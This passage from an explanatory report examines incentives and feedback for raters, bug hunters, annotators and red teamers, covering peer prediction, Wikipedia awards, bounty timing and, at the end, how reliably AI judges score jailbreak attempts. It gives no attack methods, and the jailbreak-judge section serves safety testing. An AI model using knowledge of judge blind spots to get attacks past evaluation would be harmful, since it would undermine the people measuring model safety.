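If the new score did change how people rated, they may have been conforming, or partisans may have started judging notes more fairly. X would see a weaker link between viewpoint and rating in either case. Twitter wanted fairer judgments, and it later credited the requirement with a large improvement in average note quality, but this is the company's own account, from a period when it had also changed the standard for success. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a Republican who approves of a Democrat's note was persuaded by it or was protecting her score.

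After October, X's formula predicted the following week's ratings less accurately, and its average squared error rose by 76%. The researchers see this as a sign of strategic behaviour, but it fits poorly with the model. If ρ is 0.6 for every note, a report contains only 60% of the random error in a rater's own view, plus 40% of the error in her forecast. Ratings should then become easier to predict, unless the error in forecasts is more than twice as large as the error in raters' own views. An influx of new raters and topics would explain the extra error more simply.

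Conformity probably explains some of what happened, because raters had an incentive to conform and several measures moved in the expected direction. It's unclear how much it explains, because many other things changed in the same weeks. Comparing a contributor's ratings in the days before and after she earns her fifth point would be a better test. If she rates to gain permission to write, her ratings should become more independent once she has it.

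### Weighting raters by how steady their errors are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different way to decide whose ratings count. Their method has four steps:

1. Run X's existing formula on all the ratings.
2. For every rating, calculate the error, meaning the actual rating minus the one the formula predicted.
3. For each rater, average the squares of her errors.
4. Run the formula again, with each rater weighted by 1 divided by that average.

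A rater whose errors are typically 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.01 and a weight of 100. If her errors were typically 0.3, her average squared error would be 0.09 and her weight 11, so the steadier rater counts nine times as much. The formula has already allowed for each rater's viewpoint, so politics don't affect the weight, and someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep her influence.

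The researchers tested this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using each week's results to predict the next week's ratings. Compared with the existing formula, the average error was 5.7% lower and the median error 28% lower. The gap suggests that the method improved predictions of typical ratings much more than it reduced the largest errors.

They argue that better predictions would let X publish notes after fewer ratings. Publishing sooner would be valuable because research they cite found about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took around 48 hours. They tested how well the method predicts ratings, but not whether it publishes notes sooner or picks more accurate ones.

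The method's weakness is that it also gives high weights to raters who are consistently biased. A contributor who approves of every note from her own side and rejects every note from the other is very predictable once the formula accounts for her viewpoint, so she gets a high weight. The formula corrects for her political bias, but not for a prejudice that doesn't follow the political divide, such as a dislike of notes that cite foreign newspapers. If many consistent raters share that prejudice, their weight will make those notes look less helpful than they are.

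Conformists do well too. A contributor who always reports what she expects everyone else to think, and is typically off by 0.1, gets a weight of 100. An expert rates ten notes and matches the formula's prediction exactly on nine. She rates the tenth at 0 because she alone has spotted a fabricated source, but the formula predicted 0.9. Her average squared error is 0.81 ÷ 10 = 0.081, so her weight is about 12. The conformist counts about eight times as much as the expert, which the method was meant to prevent.

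Anyone who understood the rule could also raise their weight by rating only notes with an obvious answer. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weighting is the most precise of its kind when everyone reports honestly (ρ = 1). They write that whether it would make people more honest is "a separate behavioral question".

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, a way to reward honest opinions when nobody knows the right answer. Two people rate the same item. The organiser uses the first person's rating to forecast the second person's, and pays the first person according to how good the forecast was, rather than simply for agreeing.

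Suppose the organiser knows from experience how one rater's rating of a note relates to another's. When one rater finds a note helpful, there is an 80% chance that a second rater will too. When the first finds it unhelpful, there is still a 60% chance that the second will find it helpful, because most notes are decent.

Paying raters for agreeing with the eventual outcome would fail here. A rater who dislikes a note would have a 60% chance of being paid if she called it helpful and a 40% chance if she told the truth, so she would lie.

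Under peer prediction, her report sets the forecast. "Helpful" sets it at 80%, and "not helpful" sets it at 60%. Her payment in dollars is

1 − (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 if the second rater says "helpful" and 0 if he doesn't. If she dislikes the note and says so, she earns $0.84 when he likes it and $0.64 when he doesn't, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = $0.76. If she lies, she earns $0.96 or $0.36, which averages $0.72.

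| What she thinks | Average payment for the truth | Average payment for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $0.84 | $0.80 |
| Not helpful | $0.76 | $0.72 |

She earns more by telling the truth in both cases, even though she expects most people to disagree with her when she dislikes a note. The difference is only four cents. An organiser can increase it by multiplying all the payments, but that costs more.

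The calculation assumes that the second rater is honest, and that both raters and the organiser agree on the 80% and 60%. In a new red-teaming project, nobody would have the records to work those numbers out.

Raters can also exploit the method by colluding. If everyone calls every note helpful, the forecast is always 80% and the result is always 1, so everyone earns $0.96, compared with an average of $0.82 for honest raters. Lazy raters could start doing the same without talking to one another, once they notice that it pays more.

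*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people on the internet played a peer-prediction game over many rounds. Players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information. When the organisers did not use peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth. Paying people by peer prediction can therefore be worse than not using it, at least where honesty takes no more effort than lying.

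Later versions reduce the reward for giving the same answer every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) studies one version in which a rater gains when she and another rater agree about the same item and loses when their answers to different items agree. In the example above, honest raters agree on the same note 70% of the time and on two unrelated notes 62.5% of the time, so their net gain is 7.5 points. Raters who always say "helpful" agree 100% of the time in both cases and gain nothing.

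Raters can still coordinate on something irrelevant. If half of all notes contain a link, and everyone rates exactly those notes helpful, raters will agree 100% of the time on the same note and 50% of the time on different notes. That 50-point gap is far larger than honest raters get. Any easily seen feature unrelated to quality would work, such as the length of an answer when people are comparing chatbots.

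### The Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to score answers without the organiser's prior knowledge. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

It works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. In the example above, a rater who finds a note unhelpful expects 40% of the others to say the same, while a rater who finds it helpful expects only 20% to call it unhelpful. Each rater therefore has reason to think the others underestimate how common her view is, so her best way to pick a surprisingly common answer is to give her real one.

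The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

with a geometric mean as the average. If 40% of raters call the note unhelpful, and all of them predict as described, the average prediction for "not helpful" is 26.4%. That answer scores ln(40 ÷ 26.4) = 0.42. "Helpful" got 60% of the votes but an average prediction of 71.3%, so it scores −0.17. Raters in the minority can therefore win, which never happens when the organiser pays for agreement with the majority. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that people take the second question seriously.

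Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and differ only in what each has noticed. Community Notes raters from opposite political camps may not start with the same beliefs. Contributors also have to trust the method, since few will work through the logarithms.

A group could manipulate the scores by submitting false predictions. If one rater in ten predicts that only 0.1% of people will say "not helpful", the average prediction falls from 26.4% to about 15%, and the score for "not helpful" rises from 0.42 to 0.97. The false predictors lose heavily on the second part of the score, but they could be throwaway accounts, while the rest of the group answers "not helpful" and gets the higher score.

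In the best-known practical test of this method, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own conduct. They promised some respondents a larger donation to charity if the method rated their answers as more truthful. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. People rarely invent a confession like that, so the method probably did make answers more honest. But these respondents only had the promise of a larger donation, whereas note raters would get repeated scores from which they could learn to beat the system.

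These two methods are attractive to an organiser with slow verdicts because they can score someone as soon as enough other people have answered, even if nobody will know the truth for months.

### Forecasts that take decades to check

Forecasting tournaments have an extreme version of the same delay. If the question is whether a catastrophe will occur by 2100, most of the forecasters will die before the organiser can score their answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggested dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and scoring each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast.

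This approach relies on the other group also thinking hard about the question. A rater who can't talk to them or see their answers can then best predict their conclusion by working out the most reasonable answer herself. In Community Notes, by contrast, raters know a lot about how notes usually fare, and the outcome depends on whoever happens to rate each note.

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known, so that they could check the results. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored on what actually happened. The researchers then used the method to estimate how various Covid policies would affect the number of deaths. This showed that the method is usable, but not that the estimates were right, because nobody could observe what would have happened under every policy.

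The test supports using reciprocal scoring to make people put in effort, but it provides less support for using it on the long-term questions it was designed for. Both groups can look up similar facts for a question about next month and are unlikely to be badly wrong together, but they may well share the same mistake about a distant or unfamiliar development.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, using reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. One of the shorter-range questions was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, but forecasters with excellent records had given this a 2.3% chance, and subject experts had given it 8.6%.

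If reciprocal scoring had applied, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from a median of 5%, a forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.20 and a forecast of 5% would have received none. Scoring against the actual outcome would have given the 50% forecast a penalty of 0.25 and the 5% forecast a penalty of 0.90. Reciprocal scoring would therefore have ranked the more accurate forecaster lower for three years.

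She could have avoided that by reporting the number she expected from the others instead of her own, like the Community Notes rater with a ρ of zero. Members of the two groups could also agree on a number in advance, or all settle on an obvious one such as 50%. Keeping the groups apart makes it harder for them to agree in advance but doesn't stop them from settling on an obvious number.

One remedy is to ask each forecaster for her own probability and her prediction of the other group's median, and to score only that prediction. She then has no reason to misreport her own probability, but she also gains nothing by working on it, so the organiser has to hope that the thinking she does for the prediction carries over.

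## Do thanks, credit and money hold contributors while they wait?

An organiser who can't yet tell whether a contribution is correct can still thank the person who sent it, or pay part of what it may be worth. Experiments on Wikipedia show that thanks and symbolic awards keep some volunteers editing for longer. But most Wikipedia editors see their changes online at once, so these experiments are better evidence about the effect of recognition in general than about whether it makes up for a long wait.

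### Awards for Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia editors can give one another a "barnstar" by posting a picture of a star and a short message on the recipient's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) started with the most productive 1% of the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous month. They removed administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar, drew 200 of the remaining editors at random, and gave barnstars to 100 of them.

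Over the next 90 days, five of the 100 recipients made no edits, compared with 14 of the 100 editors in the control group. The median recipient made about 1.94 times as many article edits in those 90 days as in the 30 days before the award. The figure for the control group was 1.21, and the ratio between the two is the 60% increase in productivity that Restivo and van de Rijt report. An editor who kept up the same pace would have reached 3, so both groups slowed down and the award only reduced the drop. Twelve recipients later got more barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the control group, and those may have helped too.

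In a 2014 follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt also gave barnstars to less prolific editors who were still in the top tenth. Output rose only among the top 1%. Among the others, recipients were more likely to quit than editors who got nothing. The top group was probably the same 200 people as in the original study, since both groups included 19 who never edited again, so its result doesn't count as a second confirmation.

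They also checked whether a barnstar had more effect if the person had edited the day before receiving it. It did not, but they looked only at that one day, so the result tells us little about waits of a month.

In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) tested an award for newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Newcomers there need an established editor to approve their changes before the public can see them, so they wait for a verdict much as bug hunters do. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and people whose article edits had all disappeared, then gave an award called "Edelweiss with Star" to a random 150 of the roughly 370 remaining newcomers. Winners got a message on their own page, and their usernames went on a public list.

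| Time after the award | Active, with award | Active, without |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The difference is statistically significant in every row but the last. "Active" includes talking to other editors as well as writing. If we count only edits to articles, the first-month figures are 36% and 32%. Some winners also received a second or third award in the first six months, so one message in the first month may not explain the whole effect.

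The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about less active people. Restivo and van de Rijt's barnstars looked like they came from another user, while Gallus's award came from an official committee under the Swiss Wikipedia portal, and its recipients had passed a screening. The recipients also differed in experience, since Restivo and van de Rijt's were in the top tenth of editors and Gallus's were newcomers. Nobody varied these features separately, so we can't tell which mattered.

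Some of Gallus's winners thought somebody had judged a particular piece of their work. The award page didn't mention that winners were drawn at random from acceptable newcomers, and one winner thanked his mentor for help with the article he believed had won him the award. If an organiser did this with red teamers, a contributor could easily take the award as a judgement of their work and keep submitting the same kind of attack. It would be safer to thank people for taking part and tell them that the assessment is still to come, though this might have a weaker effect than an award people think they have earned.

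### Smaller gestures, and awards that backfire

Since 2013, Wikipedia editors have had a button for thanking each other privately. Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab tested it on 15,558 editors of the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias by encouraging volunteers to thank half of them. According to Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020), this raised two-week retention by an average of 2 percentage points, including a rise from 11% to 13% on the Arabic Wikipedia. Editors in the thanked half also sent 43% more thanks to others, but the lab detected no change in the time they spent editing over six weeks.

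*Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2020) describes the lab's second experiment, which studied the people who send thanks. Experienced editors who wrote to thank four contributors did not become more active afterwards than editors who did routine tasks, and any improvement in how they felt about their work was too small to distinguish from chance. A triage team that starts thanking people should therefore count it as extra work.

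Bayer also mentions that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University withdrew a planned experiment on rewards in 2019, after English Wikipedia editors resisted it. The Cornell lab and Gallus had both worked with the editors from the start.

Awards can also make people do less. In *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, Robinson, Gallus and colleagues ran an experiment with 15,329 American school students. They offered some students an award for perfect attendance in advance, surprised others with an award for past attendance, and gave the rest nothing. The offer made no difference on average, and attendance fell once it had ended. Students who got the surprise award later missed more school than students who got nothing.

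A follow-up survey experiment suggested that students took the surprise award to mean that they had already done more than their classmates, and more than the school expected. Only 2% of the teachers in a separate survey predicted that a surprise award would lower attendance. School is compulsory and dull for many students, so volunteers may well react differently. Still, telling a rater that she has rated more notes than 90% of contributors gives her a similar reason to take a break.

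Recognition can affect what people make as well as how much. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* reports an experiment in which researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to 905 users' posts. Recipients, especially new users, then posted more often and wrote longer posts. But an earlier version of the research, *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (Burtch, He and colleagues, 2019), found that the extra posts were less original. A red teamer who gets an award for one attack might likewise submit several variations of it.

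### What a delay does to a payment

Psychologists often describe how people value a delayed payment with the formula

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose a hunter has a k of 0.01. A bounty of $1,000 that arrives after 90 days is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.9 = $526 to her now, and $600 after 7 days is worth 600 ÷ 1.07 = $561. She would rather have the smaller bounty.

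The k of 0.01 is only an illustration, and k varies widely between people. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) offered people choices between a small sum immediately and a larger sum, up to $85, after a delay of up to six months. The average k was about 0.013 in their comparison group and 0.025 among heroin users. Their questionnaire can measure values from 0.00016 to 0.25.

| k | $1,000 after 90 days | $600 after 7 days |
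|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | $986 | $599 |
| 0.01 | $526 | $561 |
| 0.013 | $461 | $550 |
| 0.025 | $308 | $511 |
| 0.25 | $43 | $218 |

Hunters whose discount rate, k, is above about 0.0085 would prefer the faster bounty. People usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so for a $1,000 bounty many hunters probably have a lower k than these averages and would choose to wait.

The formula also predicts that people will change their minds. A month before she has anything to submit, the hunter with a k of 0.01 values the $1,000, then 120 days away, at $455 and the $600, then 37 days away, at $438, so she picks the program that pays more. On the day she submits, she wishes she had picked the faster one. This may partly explain why hunters complain more about slow replies than about advertised rates, although a slow reply also leaves them unsure whether they will be paid.

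The timing of a reward may also affect how much people like the work. *It's About Time* (Woolley and Fishbach, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which people who got a bonus sooner were more interested in the task itself than people who got the same bonus later. This effect was separate from the effect of the bonus's size. Woolley and Fishbach think that when a reward comes quickly, people begin to experience the reward as part of the activity. Their participants did short tasks such as watching a news programme, which are very different from months of bug hunting.

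Organisers can combine quick and slow rewards. *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players look for questions about pictures that an AI model gets wrong. Players earned points at the end of each session of ten pictures, competed on a weekly leaderboard for $150 cash prizes, and were promised cryptocurrency later. More than 50,000 people joined within weeks. Since all the rewards were open to everyone, we can't tell which attracted people, or whether the points would have kept anyone playing without the promise of money.

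### Paying at triage or after the fix

A company can pay a bug hunter when triage confirms her report, as HackerOne has recommended, or wait until its engineers fix the flaw, as Apple normally does.

The choice decides who loses when something goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | If the company pays at triage | If it pays after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The fix takes months | The hunter already has her money | The hunter waits |
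| The flaw is less serious than it looked | The company has paid too much | The hunter gets less than she expected |
| The flaw is more serious than it looked | The hunter gets too little, unless the company adds to it | The company can pay the right amount |
| The report was wrong after all | The company has lost the money | Nobody has paid |

A bug hunter can't control how fast the engineers work, so delaying her payment until they fix the bug gives her no useful incentive. The company still has some reason to hold money back, because it may need her to answer questions, test the fix and keep quiet about the bug in the meantime.

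Suppose a company pays $1,000 per report at triage, and 5% of these reports later turn out to be wrong. It wastes about $53 for every valid report. Getting the money after 7 days instead of 90 is worth about $408 more to a hunter with a k of 0.01, and about $76 more to one with a k of 0.001. Paying early would then be a cheap way to make the bounty more attractive. If 30% of the reports were wrong, though, the company would waste about $429 per valid report, and people who invent flaws would have more reason to try.

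Splitting the payment limits that loss. If the company pays $300 at triage and $700 after the fix, the bounty is worth $649 to the hunter with a k of 0.01, up from $526, and the company loses only $300 on a mistake. The comparison between early and late payment is still only a calculation. Sridhar and Ng's study of HackerOne, for example, included how long fixes took but not when each program paid.

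### What larger bounties buy

Sridhar and Ng estimated that hunters' price elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical program, so a program that pays 10% more gets only 1% to 2% more valid reports. Doubling the median bounty of about $367 would get the median program an extra half a report a month, but would raise its monthly bill from about $1,470 to $3,300. Each additional report would therefore cost around $3,700, or ten times the old price.

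That estimate is probably too pessimistic because it counts trivial and dangerous flaws equally, while a company might raise its bounties to get more reports of dangerous ones.

In July 2024, Google's bug bounty program raised its rewards by up to 200% for the flaws with the greatest impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang et al., 2025) found that Google received more high-value reports afterwards. Some came from experienced hunters who had shifted their attention, and others from skilled people who were new to the program. The study compares one company before and after a change, so it can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that large bounties work best when a company reserves them for serious flaws.

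Hunters probably also differ in how much they care about the size of the bounty. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners barely respond to it, because they want experience and exposure, while the best hunters have plenty of other offers. Google was already paying some established hunters a retainer, a regular fee for taking part, plus bonuses for what they found. A retainer would also help when verdicts are slow, because hunters would have an income while they wait.

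### Can pay displace willing effort?

Some psychologists and economists argue that paying people for something they already like doing can make them less willing to do it. People may start to think they do it for the money, or feel that somebody else is in control, and then stop when the pay stops. Santy and colleagues apply this argument to data for AI. They say platforms respond to hurried work with more pay and tighter control, which makes the work even less interesting.

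Santy and colleagues collected no new data for this paper and rely partly on the experiment with children who liked drawing. A third group in that experiment got a reward they hadn't expected. These children kept drawing in their free time, and their pictures were as good as those of children who got nothing, so the harm came from promising the reward rather than from giving it.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested small payments on volunteers. Israeli school pupils collecting for charity raised less when they earned 1% of what they collected than when they earned nothing. Pupils who earned 10% raised more than those who earned 1%, but no more than the unpaid pupils. A token bounty of $20 could therefore motivate people less than a thank-you note, at least if they would have helped anyway.

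There is also good evidence that pay increases effort. Santy and colleagues cite several studies to support the view that higher pay leads to more effort and better work, but one of them supports only the claim about effort. Mason and Watts (2009) found that crowdworkers did more tasks when they earned more for each, but did not do them any better.

Pay may do more damage when other people can see it. *Awards* (Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy, 2025) reviews experiments in which being watched made people work harder for a good cause, but the effect was smaller when they were also paid, because observers might think they were doing it for the money. The review also describes a way round this, in which researchers promised people a payment and later let them give it up, so that they could show themselves they had not acted for money. Bug bounty programs could do something similar by letting hunters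 donate their rewards.

Santy and colleagues suggest recognising contributors after the fact, without announcing it beforehand. This is compatible with Woolley and Fishbach's finding that early rewards make work more enjoyable, because a reward can be both unannounced and quick, such as an unexpected $50 the day after somebody submits a good attack. Such rewards can't stay unexpected for long, because people who have received two will expect a third. Surprise rewards can also backfire, as the school experiment showed.

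Most bug hunters and paid annotators expected money from the start, so paying them displaces less willingness to work for free. Hunters kept reporting flaws to curl after its bounty ended, though AI tools made reporting much easier. Payment is probably riskiest for Community Notes. If X began to pay a dollar for each published note, it might attract people who write for the money and put off some who already write for free.

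### Public credit

Some contributors can turn credit into money later. Sridhar and Ng explain that hunters want publicity to gain standing in the hacking community, to impress employers and, in a few cases, to build careers as consultants. They cite HackerOne, which observed that hunters become much more active on a program once it starts publishing its reports. But an organisation may make other improvements when it starts publishing reports, so publicity may explain only part of the increase.

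Credit can also work when it has no use outside the community. Gallus's newcomers wrote under usernames they had just adopted, so the award did nothing for their careers. At least 5.8% of the winners displayed the award on their user pages. X could therefore publicly credit Community Notes contributors, who write under aliases, without revealing who they are.

Organisers can give some kinds of credit much earlier than others:

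| Kind of credit | Earliest practical time | What may have to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private thanks | On submission | Nothing |
| A place in a hall of fame | After triage | Which flaw the person found, until the fix is out |
| A name in a security advisory | When the advisory appears | Everything until then |
| Co-authorship of a research paper | When the paper appears, often months later | Attacks that still work |

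Co-authorship attracts academics in particular. Humanity's Last Exam offered it to people whose questions the organisers accepted, so the offer encouraged the same shortcuts as the prize money.

A company can often name a bug hunter during an embargo without describing the flaw. It could list everyone who had a report confirmed that quarter and add the details after the fixes. In a small program, even this may reveal too much, because attackers who see the name of a well-known specialist in login systems will know where to look.

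Confidentiality agreements can rule out public credit. A red teamer who tests an unreleased AI model may not be allowed to tell anyone that the model exists. The developer can still thank her privately and pay her promptly. It could also agree on a date after which she may name the project, so she knows when she can put it on her CV.

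## What can be checked and reported back before the verdict?

An organiser can often partly assess a contributor's work well before the verdict, for example by setting tasks it has already solved, asking other contributors, or running an AI judge. Sharing the results tells her something about the quality of her work, which a thank-you message or an early payment doesn't. These checks are quick because they measure something easier to judge than what the organiser cares about, and contributors can mistake their results for the verdict.

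### Tasks with known answers

Suppose an annotator labels 500 comments a week as threatening or harmless, and experts have already decided the correct labels for 50 of them. The organiser can score her on those 50 as soon as she finishes, even if nobody ever checks the other 450.

Her score is less precise than it looks. If she gets a share p of n known-answer items right, the 95% margin of error is about

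1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If this annotator scores 80% on 50 items, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so her true accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin to about 5.5 points takes four times as many items, so she would have to label 200, which means four weeks of work instead of one.

Short tests therefore pass and fail many of the wrong people. Suppose the pass mark is 70%:

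| Known-answer items | Chance that someone with 80% accuracy fails | Chance that someone with 60% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 38% |
| 50 | 3% | 10% |
| 200 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) needed human labels for thousands of chatbot responses. Before outside labellers could start, they had to take a quiz of ten examples that were already labelled. A quiz that short can show who has misunderstood the task, but it can't rank the people who have understood it. The researchers also reviewed 90 finished assignments themselves and agreed with 95% of the labels.

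An organiser who includes test items with known answers has to decide whether to show contributors those answers. The astronomy project Space Warps chose to show them. Its volunteers searched telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones into arcs. The organisers added simulated lenses to some real images and immediately told each volunteer by message whether she had spotted one. They also used these results to decide how much weight to give her other classifications.

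Showing annotators the answers helps them learn, but it reveals which items are tests. Suppose the organiser has a bank of 100 test items and gives each annotator 50 a week, picked at random. In the second week, about half will be repeats. An annotator with 80% accuracy who remembers the repeats will score about 90% without getting any better at the job. Annotators may also share the answers. If the organiser gives only a weekly score, the items stay usable for longer, but annotators can't see which mistakes they made.

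Known-answer items also tend to be easy, because organisers can be most confident of the answer when experts agree. If an annotator is right about 95% of easy comments and 60% of hard ones, and half of the real comments are hard, her true accuracy is 77.5%. A test made only of easy comments would put it at 95%. Her weekly feedback would be reassuring but wouldn't cover the comments she finds difficult.

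### Fake guns in airport luggage

Airport security uses known-answer items because real threats are so rare that a screener might never learn whether she would catch one. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and a message then tells her that it was artificial. If she misses it, a message tells her so.

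The fake threats may also keep screeners alert. In a laboratory experiment, people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's performance afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. An annotator looking for the occasional dangerous answer among thousands of harmless ones works under similar conditions.

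Adding test items also changes what the organiser measures. If fake guns are far more common than real ones, screeners will be more watchful than they would be without the fakes, so their scores apply only while the fakes continue. They may also learn to notice signs that software added the object, which doesn't help them find a real gun. The organiser of a red-teaming or annotation project can reduce the second problem by using old submissions with settled verdicts instead of inventing examples.

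### Annotators who tire, disagree or ask a chatbot

Known-answer items can reveal fatigue, though seldom in one person. If an annotator gets 80% of 50 items right in her first hour and 70% of another 50 in her fourth, the drop could easily be luck. The organiser would have to combine results from many annotators. He would also have to compare each person's early work with her own later work, because annotators who tire quickly may stop after two hours, and those still working in the fourth hour aren't a fair sample.

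Where there are no known answers, organisers often give the same item to several people and check whether they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two annotators who mark 95% of comments harmless at random, without reading any, will still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

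The two annotators who read nothing would get a kappa of about zero. But careful annotators can also get a low kappa, because people can disagree honestly about whether a picture is offensive. Telling a contributor that she disagreed with the others doesn't tell her she was wrong, and it may teach her to conform, as with raters on Community Notes.

Both checks work badly when annotators let a chatbot answer for them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on an online platform that supplies research participants, and 34% said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. The share of answers that AI writes could be much lower, because the 34% includes anyone who had ever done so, or higher if people are reluctant to admit using AI. Clicking on the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so people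 have less reason to use a chatbot for preference votes.

An AI program can pass known-answer items. Westwood (2025) built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, though this demonstrates what is possible and doesn't measure how many respondents are AI programs. Agreement checks can mislead the organiser, because ten annotators who paste the same comment into the same chatbot will probably agree, and the organiser will take their agreement as a sign of quality.

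Even fairly accurate software for detecting AI-written text can make many false accusations. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 200 out of 1,000 answers, the software flags 160 of those and 40 human answers, so one accusation in five is wrong. If AI wrote only 50, the software flags 40 of them and about 48 human answers, so most accusations are wrong. An honest volunteer whose first feedback is a false accusation has a good reason to leave.

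How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants from people. Some entrants in a bounty for attacks on Anthropic's models used other AI models to help develop their attacks. An attack that works is useful no matter who thought of it, but a preference vote is useful only if a person holds the preference.

### Feedback from other contributors

Contributors who are waiting for a verdict could review one another's work. Kulkarni, Bernstein and Klemmer (2015) tested whether the speed of such reviews matters, using a system called PeerStudio. Students who submitted a draft first reviewed two classmates' drafts, then got comments on their own and could revise it. The researchers randomly assigned students to get comments on their drafts quickly, about a day later, or not at all. Students who got quick comments produced better final work than those who got none. The researchers could not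 detect a benefit from comments that came a day later.

This is some of the best evidence that speed itself matters, since both groups with early feedback got the same kind of comments. But it concerns the quality of coursework, and students can't easily drop a class because a review is late. A day also matters more to a student with an assignment due that week than to a bug hunter who expects to wait a month.

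Reviewing someone's work may teach a person as much as being reviewed. In *Learning by Reviewing* (2011), Cho and MacArthur had some physics students rate and comment on other students' reports, while others only read the reports. The students who reviewed then wrote better reports of their own than those who only read. A contributor could get this benefit without waiting for anyone to look at her work.

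Red teamers have reasons to keep their work from each other, however. Entrants competing for the same prize won't want to show a rival an attack that works, and a bug hunter mustn't reveal a flaw during an embargo. Two inexperienced contributors may also confirm each other's mistakes. An organiser could avoid most of these problems by asking newcomers to judge old reports, then showing them how experts ruled and why. Newcomers would learn what a valid report looks like before writing one, and nobody would have to reveal a live attack.

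### An AI model as the first judge

Automatic judges give the fastest feedback in red teaming. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed, evaluation ranged from a yes or no after the attempt to a numerical score that helped shape the next attack. The judge is often an AI model that checks the target's response against the harmful request to determine whether the target complied.

Two figures describe its errors. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and precision is the share of its acceptances that are real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges, using 596 responses that people had already labelled:

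| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this job | 97% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a general chat model | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general chat model | 6% | 89% |

A red teamer with the third judge would hear about only one in six of her successes, so she would probably drop attacks that worked. With the first judge, she would hear about nearly all of her successes, but would also be told that some failed attacks had worked.

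The three chat models are small, and Gao didn't adjust their instructions to improve the results, so a contest with a stronger model and carefully written instructions should do better. But precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. Nearly half of Gao's responses were harmful, and we can work out from the figures that the HarmBench classifier wrongly accepted about 16% of the harmless ones. If it marked 1,000 attempts with the same error rates and only 30 had worked, it would accept 29 of those and about 155 failures, so fewer than one in six of its acceptances would be right.

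The error rates also vary. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses, but when Schwinn and colleagues tested it on answers to plain harmful requests, its accuracy ranged from 45% to 58% depending on the target model. Across different attacks and targets, the four judges they tested did little better than chance. This is partly because people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. A contestant's judge would get those refusals right, but she most needs feedback on her hardest cases.

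Adding more judges may not help. Schwinn and colleagues found requests where nearly all the judges agreed with each other but not with the human labels. Newer judges also differ from each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test that uses attacks spread over several messages, two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for two of the target models.

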